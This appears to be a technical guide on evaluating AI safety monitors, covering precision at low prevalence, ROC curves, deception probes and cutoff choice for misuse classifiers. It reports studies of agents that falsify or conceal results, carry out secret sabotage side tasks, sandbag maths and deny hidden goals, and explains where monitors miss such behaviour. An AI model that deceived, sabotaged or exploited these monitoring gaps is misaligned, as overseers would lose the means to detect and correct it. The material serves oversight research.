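The rows can't be used to rank the monitors, since each study has its own target and its own harmless cases. The last three rows also use rates averaged over ten kinds of manipulation, and precision varies between kinds. Some of the false flags in those rows may be correct, because an answer can contain a manipulation other than the one the researchers planted. However, the planted manipulations were overt and confined to a single answer, which should have made them easier to catch. Srivastav and colleagues also tried a newer model, GPT-5.4, with the general description. Its false positive rate was 10%, half of GPT-4.1's, but it missed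 more of the manipulations (27%). Later models may do better, but a judge would need a false positive rate below 0.1% to reach even 50% precision at a prevalence of 0.1%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell from the opening steps of an agent's run, each acceptable by itself, that the run will end in something unethical, such as rigged PhD admissions. It reports the share of unethical runs missed and the precision at a fixed prevalence of 8%. GPT-5.4 had 100% precision but missed 31% of the unethical runs. Google's Gemma 3 27B missed 14%, but its precision was 35%. No model met the researchers' standard of at least 70% precision with at most 25% missed.

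Fixing the prevalence makes the models comparable and is far more informative than a score on a balanced test, but it doesn't show how a monitor would perform on rarer targets. A precision of 1.00 means the test counted no false flags, but a small test could easily miss a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the prevalence were also 0.1%, that false positive rate would make about six in ten of GPT-5.4's flags false.

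### Where the 8% comes from

Two of these studies use a rate of about 8%, for different reasons. Felicia and colleagues chose the make-up of their dataset, and they defend 8.1% as conservative because agents in other safety benchmarks fail from 24% to over 80% of the time. Those benchmarks are full of situations in which an agent might do harm, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

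The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* is the share of malicious requests that research published in 2023 and 2024 found in real conversations between people and chatbots. *PreAct-Bench* is about misbehaving agents, and it acknowledges in a footnote that the 8% is not the share of agents that misbehave, only the closest proxy. The figure is better suited to estimating misuse of a chatbot, but "malicious" in those datasets may include many requests that a monitor for cyberattacks or weapons would ignore, and a narrower target has a lower prevalence.

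Prevalence also depends on what the operator counts. If the 100 harmful exchanges in a million come from 20 of 50,000 accounts, prevalence is 0.01% per exchange but 0.04% per account. The prevalence in Bayes' rule has to refer to the same unit as the two error rates.

### Correcting the flag rate

An operator can't reliably estimate prevalence in live traffic by counting the monitor's flags, because the count is subject to the same errors the operator is trying to allow for. In the million-exchange example, the true prevalence is 0.01%, but the low cutoff flags 1.01% of the traffic and the high cutoff flags 0.056%. Using the flag rate as the prevalence would give an estimate about 100 times too high with the low cutoff and almost six times too high with the high cutoff.

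Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for disease screening. Its derivation, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets it out, starts from the fact that the flag rate q is the sum of real and false flags:

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives:

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

At the low cutoff, q is 1.0094%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 1% leaves 0.0094%, and dividing by 0.94 gives the correct 0.01%. The formula can't be used if TPR and FPR are equal, because a monitor that flags real and harmless cases at the same rate provides no information about how many there are of each.

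The example used the exact false positive rate, which no operator knows. Suppose an operator estimates it from tests as 0.9% when it is really 1%. The corrected prevalence is then 0.12%, almost twelve times the true value. If the estimate is 1.1%, the corrected prevalence is −0.10%, which is impossible. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* uses a version of the formula that replaces negative estimates with zero. This operator would then report no misuse in traffic that contains 100 harmful exchanges.

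Errors of this size are normal. With 10,000 harmless exchanges to test on, the standard error of a 1% false positive rate is about 0.1 percentage points. To reduce it to 0.001 points, a tenth of the prevalence, the operator would need about 99 million exchanges known to be harmless.

The correction works much better when the target is common. If 10% of exchanges were harmful, the monitor would flag 10.4% of the traffic, and the same mistaken false-positive rate of 0.9% would give an estimate of 10.1%. The estimate is unstable when correct flags are a small share of all flags, because the correction then subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

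More testing doesn't help if the tests use the wrong cases. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction requires unbiased estimates of accuracy for the given application. A false positive rate from a benchmark rarely meets this requirement, as the gap between ordinary runs and hard negatives shows.

### Measuring with a separate sample

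Another approach is to draw a random sample of traffic and label it independently of the monitor. A plain random sample is wasteful when the target is rare. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 exchanges contains one harmful exchange on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has a way round this for content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for more than a year. It estimates the share of views that go to such content in three steps:

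1. Draw a random sample of the day's content, in which items with many views or a high risk score have a better chance of selection.
2. Have a language model label each sampled item according to the written policy.
3. Divide each sampled item's views by its chance of selection. Add up the results for the items that break the rules, and divide by the total for all sampled items. Of two items with equal views, one that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much.

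The risk scores come from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement, but they affect only which items enter the sample. Worse scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high with the scores as with sampling by views alone.

The labelling model also makes mistakes. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts mainly to keep false positives down, and people check a random part of each day's sample. As a rule of thumb, the team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At that point, subtracting the false positive rate removes only about a tenth of the estimate, so a small error in that rate has little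 effect on the result.

An AI developer could sample exchanges in the same way, although privacy rules may limit who can read them. Others can't take a prevalence figure from the Pinterest paper, because the company keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential.

Once a monitor is running, its precision is easier to measure than the prevalence of harmful exchanges. Reviewers can label a random 1,000 of the 10,094 flags at the low cutoff and should find nine or ten real ones. Prevalence and recall are harder to estimate because both also depend on the harmful exchanges the monitor missed, which here are five among 989,906 unflagged exchanges. A random 1,000 of the unflagged exchanges will almost certainly contain no harmful ones, and that result is compatible with anything up to about 3,000 misses.

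### When low precision is tolerable

A precision of 0.94% may be acceptable if little happens after a flag. To find each harmful exchange, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 exchanges without a monitor, but only 106 with the low cutoff. If a flag only triggers a quick automatic check or saves the exchange for later study, 9,999 false flags per million exchanges may be less of a problem than the 35 extra harmful exchanges that the high cutoff would miss.

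The consequences of a cutoff depend on what happens after a flag. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, the low cutoff takes about 840 hours of work per million exchanges and the high one takes 47. If the monitor blocks the reply, the low cutoff turns away one harmless request in a hundred. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security, where acting on every signal is costly when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies to address this.

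False flags take time to review, and they can also lead reviewers to dismiss real ones. Axelsson argued that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate every one. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If people reviewing an AI monitor's flags behave similarly, they will dismiss some of the real ones, and the monitor's recall will overstate what it and its reviewers catch together. This problem doesn't arise when software handles the flags.

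False flags also affect some users more than others. The tool-call detector flagged hard negatives more than three times as often as ordinary runs. If a misuse classifier behaves similarly, its false flags will be concentrated among people whose legitimate work looks like misuse, such as security researchers and toxicologists. A delay that barely affects the average user could interrupt these people several times a day.

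## Reading the ROC curve of a deception monitor

If fewer than 1% of agent runs are deceptive, a monitor that flags 1% of honest runs will raise more false flags than true ones. An operator therefore needs a cutoff with a very low false positive rate, and such cutoffs lie at the far left edge of the ROC curve.

An operator can read the curve by starting from the number of false flags its reviewers can handle. Suppose an agent service completes 50,000 runs a day, nearly all of them honest, and its reviewers can clear 500 false flags a day. The highest false positive rate they can handle is then 1%. The operator finds 1% on the horizontal axis and reads the height of the curve above it, which is the share of deceptive runs the monitor would catch. The operator can't use the cutoffs that fall on the remaining 99% of the axis.

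### Two monitors with the same AUROC

AUROC weights all false positive rates equally. *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) defines it as the integral of the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, which makes it the average true positive rate across that range. The height of the curve at a false positive rate of 70% therefore counts as much as its height at 0.5%. False positive rates up to 1% span a hundredth of the plot's width and can add at most 0.01 to the total, so a monitor could catch no deception at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

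Suppose two monitors are tested on the same 100 honest runs and ten deceptive ones. Monitor A scores five of the deceptive runs above all the honest runs and the other five above only 80 of them, so its AUROC is 0.90, the average of 100% and 80%. Monitor B scores every deceptive run above only 90 of the honest runs, so its AUROC is also 0.90.

| False positive rate | Deceptive runs caught by A | Deceptive runs caught by B |
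|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0% |
| 5% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

The AUROC doesn't show which monitor is better at a given false positive rate. An operator who can tolerate a rate of 1% should use monitor A, because monitor B would catch nothing. At 10%, monitor B catches twice as much as monitor A.

Statisticians have long known about this problem and often address it with the partial AUC, which measures the area under the ROC curve only up to a chosen false positive rate. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) also sets a minimum true positive rate, which excludes cutoffs that miss too many real cases. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) objects that the partial AUC depends on a limit chosen subjectively in advance. This objection is fair for comparing medical tests in general, but it matters less for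 an operator whose review budget already sets the limit. The true positive rate at that limit is also easier to interpret than a partial area.

### Gemini's errands, read by another model

The errand study by Zhang and colleagues shows how steep a real curve can be at this edge. The agents in its probe test were Google's Gemini models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. The monitor therefore runs the transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applies probes to that model's layer 27 activations. These probes can't detect anything that happened inside Gemini and left no trace in the text.

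Each of the three probes targets one kind of deception. Falsification is explicitly claiming something that the record of the run contradicts. Concealment is leaving a known and important fact out of a report that should include it, and equivocation is using evasive wording about a known problem. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash write extra training dialogues from 12 templates. The same model judged which real runs were deceptive, voting three times on each.

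The test used 332 real Gemini runs, of which 37 contained falsification. Under the broader target, a run is deceptive if it contains any of the three kinds of deception, which adds only two runs.

| Target | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification (37 runs) | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds (39 runs) | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

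The falsification probe's AUROC of 0.979 is close to the maximum of 1, but at a false positive rate of 1% the probe caught only seven of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%). An operator who aimed for 2% and got 1% would therefore miss two-thirds of the runs the probe would have caught at 2%. These catch rates are rough because the test has so few deceptive runs. Their 95% intervals are about 10% to 34% at the 1% false positive rate and about 41% to 71% at the 2% rate.

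For the broader target, the monitor flags a run when any of the three probes exceeds its own cutoff. At a 2% false-flag rate, this combination caught 14 deceptive runs, seven fewer than the falsification probe alone, even though there were two more to find. This is probably because each added probe adds false flags, so all three cutoffs must be stricter to keep the total at 2%. If so, covering rare kinds of deception means missing more falsifications, which were nearly all the deception in this test.

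### Five probes on unfamiliar lies

Probes can do much worse when the lies differ from their training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Each training pair contained the same true fact, cut off five words before its end, once with instructions that called the assistant honest and once with instructions that called it deceptive. On new facts presented in this way, three probes had an AUROC of 1.000 and the lowest had 0.948.

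The researchers then tried two unfamiliar datasets. One has 54 examples in which the same answer is honest or dishonest depending on the background. In one, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the instructions reveal whether it does. The other dataset has 742 role-play examples, such as a student who invents a family emergency to get an extension. The table gives the combined results. Difference-of-means probes score a case along the line from the average honest activation to the average deceptive one, while the other probes use logistic regression, the sigmoid rule described earlier.

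| Probe | AUROC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean of all tokens | 0.722 | 7.5% |
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 3.3% |
| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.685 | 5.5% |
| Difference of means, mean of all tokens | 0.679 | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 2.3% |

Flagging at random would catch 1% of the lies at a false positive rate of 1%, so the weakest results are barely better than chance. The two columns also rank the probes differently. The probe with an AUROC of 0.571 caught more lies than the one with 0.679, but the difference, about nine lies against seven out of 398, could easily be luck. The study's probes for high-stakes situations, tested on familiar data with 500 examples of each kind, give a clearer example. Two of them had nearly equal AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968, but at a false positive rate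 of 1% they caught 39.8% and 68.4% of the high-stakes examples, respectively.

These results probably understate what probes can do with larger models. Role-play made up most of the unfamiliar data, and the best AUROC on it was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier logistic-regression probe reached 0.964 on the same dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model, and they think model size is a plausible reason for the gap.

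More varied training data may help too. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements a model believes are false. They tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a side task as well as the user's task. In SHADE-Arena, one of two collections of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agents' actions.

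At a false positive rate of 1%, the gap could be much larger. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did. In this case, the AUROCs understated the probes' advantage at the false positive rate that mattered. But the researchers set each cutoff on the same steps they used to measure recall, which tends to inflate the result, and they counted steps rather than whole runs. They also warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

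### A false positive rate per turn is not a rate per run

The errand study reports the share of deception caught per run, but its false positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5% are per turn. A turn is one round of the agent acting and reading the result. The monitor flags a run if it flags any of the run's turns, so a long honest run has many chances of a false flag.

If each turn has a false positive rate p and the errors are independent, an honest run of n turns has no flags with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the false positive rate for the run is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 2% per turn and 20 turns, that is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. An operator who mistook the 2% for the rate per run would expect 2 flagged runs per 100 honest ones but get about 33. To keep the rate per run at 1% over 20 turns, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.05%.

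Errors within a run are rarely independent. An unusual task may produce a high score at every turn, concentrating the false flags in a few runs. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) gives limits that hold whatever the dependence. If each turn has a false-flag rate of p and a run has n turns, the share of runs with at least one false flag lies between p and n times p. For a 2% rate and 20 turns, that share could be anywhere from 2%, if false flags always affect every turn of a run, to 40%, if no run gets more than one.

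Runs in the errand study averaged 16 turns, so independent errors at 2% per turn would put a false flag on about 28% of honest runs. The AUROC of 0.979 suggests that this didn't happen. If it compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 imply, a cutoff that flagged 28% of honest runs and caught only 56.8% of deceptive ones would limit the AUROC to 0.88, because the curve would be no higher than 56.8% over the first 28% of the plot. An AUROC of 0.979 is possible only if that cutoff falsely flagged at most about 5% of honest runs. Even 5% would be far below 28%, but it would be more than twice the advertised 2%.

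Comparing an AUROC for single attempts with a detection rate for whole tasks can be just as misleading. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will obey instructions planted by an attacker. These probes don't target deception, but they produce the same kind of score. Each case consisted of ten attempts at one task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. Gao then set the cutoff so that false alarms would affect at most 5% of cases, counting all ten attempts. The probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack at that cutoff. Gao had set 40 such cases in advance as the minimum for a firm conclusion.

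*E-valuator* (2025) describes a way to set the cutoff directly for whole runs. The monitor's operator records the highest score at any turn in each run of a calibration set, then chooses the cutoff from those maxima. With 1,000 honest runs and a false positive budget of 1%, the cutoff would lie near the tenth-highest maximum, or somewhat above it to allow for sampling error. This controls the false positive rate for the whole run without assuming that turns are independent. However, the cutoff is higher than one set turn by turn, so the monitor misses more deception.

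### Showing that a false positive rate is low

A monitor can have a false positive rate above zero and still produce no false flags in a test. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent honest cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/n when p is small.

If a monitor flags none of 100 honest cases, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. A developer would have to test about 6,000 honest turns with no false flags to show that the rate is below 0.05%, the level that 20-turn runs needed. One false flag would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7 divided by the number of turns, so the developer would need about 9,500 turns.

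Published tests of deception monitors are usually too small to establish a very low false positive rate. The errand study had 295 runs without falsification, so even zero false positives would only show that the rate per run is below about 1%. One of the unfamiliar datasets in the five-probe study has 27 honest examples, so zero false positives there would still leave rates up to about 11% possible. Bajwa and Poesio sensibly don't report a true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate for any test set with fewer than 100 honest examples.

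The 3/n rule also requires independent cases. A developer could collect 6,000 turns from 375 runs of 16 turns each, but if a few odd tasks cause most of the false flags, the sample contains much less information than 6,000 independent turns would. One test by Gao of agents that use business software produced 2,237 scored actions from only 28 harmless task templates plus the harmful ones.

The calibration set for that test had 23 harmless templates. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 29 to set a cutoff with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 10%, and at least 59 to show that it is below 5%. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but with so few templates no finite cutoff qualified, so the monitor never flagged anything and its false positive rate was zero. Gao reports this result as an abstention, not a success. The procedure in *E-valuator* behaves the same way when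 the calibration set is too small.

Honest runs are plentiful in ordinary traffic, although someone has to check that they are honest. Deceptive runs are harder to find. If a monitor catches about half of them, estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes nearly 100 deceptive runs, but the errand study had 37.

### How doubtful labels move the curve

A deception monitor's ROC curve depends on which cases people have labeled deceptive. These labels are often in doubt for omissions and role-play, and changing a few of them can greatly alter the left edge of the curve, where the false positive rate is low.

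Imagine a test of 1,100 runs, of which the labellers have called 1,000 honest and 100 deceptive. Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, the runs are:

1. 20 deceptive runs.
2. 20 disputed runs, in which the agent failed to mention a problem it knew about. The labellers called these honest.
3. 50 deceptive runs.
4. 490 honest runs.
5. 30 deceptive runs.
6. 490 honest runs.

A false positive rate of 1% allows ten false flags. The disputed omissions use up all ten, so the cutoff cannot go any lower, and the monitor catches 20 of the 100 deceptive runs. If a second team labels the omissions deceptive, there are 120 deceptive runs, and the monitor can catch the 90 with the highest scores before it raises a false flag. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rises from 20% to 75%, though no score has changed. The AUROC rises only from 0.837 to 0.875.

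Even a small share of wrong labels matters when the false-positive rate must be very low. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their dataset are wrong, judged against the verdicts of another language model, Claude Fable 5, which is a low rate for such a large dataset. But if 0.74% of the cases labelled honest in a test were actually deceptive, and the monitor gave those cases its highest scores, they would use up about three-quarters of a 1% allowance for false flags. A monitor could then appear to perform badly because it correctly flagged deception that the labellers had missed.

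A developer who relabels cases just because the monitor's scores don't match the labels can make almost any monitor look good, so relabelling needs further evidence. The same researchers tested probes on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For one of these, a model trained to underperform at maths, the AUROC was only 0.63. They suspect that the model didn't believe it had the goal and so wasn't lying when it denied it. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, and they also checked the model with a separate tool for interpreting activations.

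### What AUROC is good for

AUROC suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model's activations contain information about lying and has no deployment in view. *Beyond Liars' Bench* uses it as the main measure because the paper compares layers, types of probe and types of lie, and AUROC measures how well honest and deceptive states separate without depending on a particular cutoff. The paper leaves open the question of strict false-positive limits, but acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need them because wrongly accusing a model of lying can penalise honest behaviour.

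Their results show why a default cutoff would have been a poor alternative. On questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, two probes reading the same layer of a Mistral model had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62. At the default cutoff of 0.5, one caught 96% of the lies and the other caught none. The difference comes mostly from where each probe's scores fall on the scale. Comparing the percentages of lies caught is close to meaningless unless the probes have equal false positive rates.

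AUROC can also reveal that a probe ranks lies and truthful answers in the wrong order. In another part of *Beyond Liars' Bench*, models falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Several kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores, so they usually scored these lies as more honest than truthful answers. Yet a new probe trained on half of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, reached about 0.95 on the other half. The activations did contain a usable signal, but the original probes had learned a pattern that was reversed on this dataset. A true positive rate near zero at a 1% false positive rate wouldn't have distinguished a reversed signal from no signal.

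Bajwa and Poesio add the practical reason that different kinds of probe produce raw scores on different scales, so no single cutoff is fair to all of them. This is a good argument against comparing accuracy at one shared cutoff. It doesn't rule out comparing true positive rates at a fixed false positive rate, because the researcher can set each probe's cutoff from its own scores on honest cases. They make this comparison in their appendix.

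The stronger argument for AUROC is that it makes better use of a small test. In the errand study, the AUROC for falsification uses all 10,915 pairs of one deceptive and one honest run. The cutoff for a 1% false positive rate per run would depend on the three highest-scoring honest runs, so one odd run could move it a long way. Researchers comparing dozens of layers and probe designs on small datasets would often choose the luckiest design if they looked only at the left edge of the ROC curve.

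According to *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, medical researchers often screen hundreds of possible biomarkers by AUROC and then compare the whole curves of the few best. A developer could likewise shortlist probes by AUROC and then collect enough honest runs to compare them at the false positive rate the operator can accept.

Another option is to train a probe specifically for the left edge of the curve, but the evidence for this is mixed. Gao took a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request and trained it to maximise the area up to a false positive rate of 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% cutoff it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for a 5% limit did worse than the original, catching 57.4% instead of 71.9%. Gao had already seen the test results when he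 ran the 10% experiment and treats it as exploratory. Still, it shows that the probe with the higher AUROC can be the worse monitor.

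## Choosing the cutoff of a misuse classifier

An ROC curve shows which pairs of error rates a monitor can achieve, but the operator still has to choose one based on how bad a missed case is compared with a false flag. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, noted that decision analysis can help people choose a cutoff for a given situation and purpose. An operator who would rather not weight the errors can limit false positives instead, or leave the cutoff at the software's default. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published how they set cutoffs for misuse classifiers. DeepMind weighted the errors, while Anthropic limited how often the classifiers refuse ordinary users.

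### Weighing a miss against a false flag

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a probability p that an exchange is harmful. Write C_FN for the cost of a miss and C_FP for the cost of a false flag, and treat correct verdicts as free. If the operator flags the exchange, it is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the operator lets it through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

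(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

flag if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is as bad as 99 false flags, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, so the operator should flag some exchanges that are very probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out this reasoning for classifiers in general and points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The harm from each error can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as both errors use the same unit.

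Elkan's full version also allows correct verdicts to have costs, which matters if a person reviews every flag. The review takes five minutes whether the flag is real or false, so the operator should count its cost in both cases. If the review then prevents the harm, the cutoff becomes the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. With a miss worth 99 reviews, the cutoff is 1 in 99 instead of 1 in 100, so the correction is tiny for serious harms. It is larger when the two costs are close. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in the costs published with a well-known German credit dataset. Refusing a bad borrower had a cost of 0 and refusing a good one had a cost of 1, although the bank lends nothing in either case and so has the same cash flow.

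Some misses can also do more harm than others. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 to the bank. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Similarly, a misuse classifier that scores several categories of harm should have a lower cutoff for help with a nerve agent than for help with a prank, assuming false flags do equal harm in both categories.

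Doctors use a similar rule with two cutoffs. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives these cutoffs as probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one and treat without further tests above the higher one. Between them, the doctor should test the patient and act on the result. The operator of a misuse classifier can likewise send scores between two cutoffs to a second, more expensive check.

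All of this assumes that p is a real probability, but raw scores often aren't. Take again the probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts but used on traffic in which one prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false flags. The rule is then to flag a prompt when the odds of harm are better than 1 to 1,000. Before seeing the prompt's score, the odds are 1 to 9,999, so the evidence has to multiply them by about ten. In the training set, where the odds started at 1 to 1, evidence of that strength gives odds of ten to one, which is a score of 0.91. The cutoff on the raw score is therefore 0.91, even though the cutoff on the probability is about 0.1%.

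This conversion works only if prevalence is the sole difference between the training set and the traffic. Elkan also notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding the cutoff for these classifiers empirically, which an operator can do by measuring error rates at each candidate cutoff.

### Where the costs put the cutoff on the ROC curve

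With measured error rates, the operator no longer needs calibrated scores. If π is the prevalence, the average cost per exchange at a given cutoff is

π × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP

Lowering the cutoff a little raises both rates. The extra true positives save π × C_FN for each unit of TPR gained, and the extra false positives cost (1 − π) × C_FP for each unit of FPR added. The move pays as long as

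(gain in TPR) / (gain in FPR) > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The left side of the equation is the slope of the ROC curve. A typical curve gets flatter from left to right, so the operator should keep lowering the cutoff until the slope falls to the value on the right side of the equation. Medical researchers use the same condition. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses it to find cutoffs for liver stiffness in six scenarios, with the harm and benefit of the decision in place of the two costs. The paper also shows how different cutoffs would affect a virtual group of 1,000 patients, which makes the consequences easier to judge than a slope does.

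In the million-exchange example, moving from the high cutoff to the low one raises the TPR from 60% to 95% and the FPR from 0.05% to 1%. The slope between the two cutoffs is 0.35/0.0095, or about 36.8. At the example's prevalence of 0.01%, the factor (1 − π)/π is 9,999, and 9,999/36.8 is about 271. The low cutoff is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 271 times as bad as a false flag. Counting cases gives the same answer, since the low cutoff raises 9,499 more false flags and catches 35 more harmful exchanges, or about 271 false flags for each additional catch. If each false flag takes a reviewer five minutes, reviewers spend nearly 23 hours on false flags for each additional harmful exchange caught.

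The same calculation applies to two extreme policies, flagging nothing and flagging everything.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 8 | Flag nothing |
| About 8 to 271 | High cutoff |
| About 271 to 198,000 | Low cutoff |
| Above about 198,000 | Flag everything |

An operator can use this table with only a rough estimate of how bad a miss is compared with a false flag. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 to 50,000 false flags is very unsure, but should still choose the low cutoff. A better estimate matters only near a boundary, for instance if the plausible range runs from 100 to 500 false flags.

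The estimate should account for what happens after a flag, because a determined user can rephrase a request and try again. Suppose a user makes five attempts, each with an independent chance of being caught. If a flag only blocks that one reply, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 92% with the high cutoff and 23% with the low one, which is a much more serious difference than 35 exchanges in a million suggests. But if the operator reviews the account after the first flag, they would detect 99% of users who make five attempts even with the high cutoff, although some of those users would receive harmful replies first. In practice, a classifier that catches or misses a request will probably do the same with some rewordings of it. This would lower all three percentages, so fewer of these users would get a harmful reply, but fewer would be detected.

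### The weights behind the Gemini probes

For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the cutoff with the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data, a set of prompts separate from the training and test sets. They gave false positives on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false positives on hard negatives (harmless security questions that resemble attacks) a weight of 2. However, the validation data contained no hard negatives, so the last weight affected the probes' scores in the final test but not their cutoffs.

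Each cutoff therefore minimised 50 × FPR + 5 × FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of attacks missed. These weights apply to rates, and turning them into a cost per error requires a prevalence. Assume that one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. The expected cost of 10,000 prompts is then

9,999 × FPR × C_FP + 1 × FNR × C_FN

This puts the cutoffs in the same order as the researchers' formula if its two coefficients have the same ratio as their weights:

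C_FN / (9,999 × C_FP) = 5/50

So C_FN is 9,999 × 5/50 times C_FP, which treats a miss as about as bad as 1,000 false flags. An earlier version of the work used a weight of 1 for misses instead of 5, which gives 9,999 × 1/50, or about 200 false flags per miss.

These values depend heavily on the assumed prevalence. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a miss would count as much as only about 100 false flags under the final weights. The researchers say they weighted ordinary traffic heavily because attacks are rare and because they wanted to almost never flag ordinary prompts. The weights therefore combine frequency and harm in a single number, and an outsider can't separate the two without knowing the prevalence the researchers assumed.

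The change from 1 to 5 is large enough to alter the decision in the million-exchange example. The break-even of 271 lies between the two values, so the high cutoff is better under the earlier weights and the low cutoff is better under the final ones. The ratio of the weights is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best cutoff, which is 50 with the earlier weights and 10 with the final ones.

The new weight also changed the ranking of the monitors. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with language models prompted to classify each request, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They published the full results under both weightings. The table shows two of the monitors, with error rates for short prompts. The selected probe is the design the researchers chose for further experiments.

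| | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: ordinary prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash: rank by weighted test error | 1st of 16 | 8th of 15 |
| Selected probe: ordinary prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Selected probe: attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Selected probe: rank by weighted test error | 6th of 16 | 2nd of 15 |

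The prompted model answers yes or no, so it has no cutoff to adjust and its errors are the same in both columns. It fell from first to eighth because only the probes could adapt to the new error weights. With less weight on misses, the selected probe's cutoff rose, which reduced its false positives by more than two-thirds but nearly doubled the attacks it missed. Part of this change may come from selecting a different version of the probe, since the researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted error.

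A developer who asks whether a low-compute probe can replace a prompted language model would therefore reach a different conclusion from each ranking. Small differences in rank are weak evidence in both rankings, because the researchers found no statistically significant difference among their three best probe designs. But more testing would not settle whether Flash belongs first or eighth, since that depends on how much worse a miss is than a false flag.

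Kramár and colleagues say they changed the weight once, because the earlier one seemed to give few false positives but extremely high miss rates. Their own probes took the top two places under the earlier weights, but two prompted Gemini models ranked above every probe under the final ones. So they probably didn't make the change to favor their own method, which is a common concern when researchers change a measure after seeing results. It is more plausible that they saw from the first results what a weight of 1 meant in practice and didn't want it.

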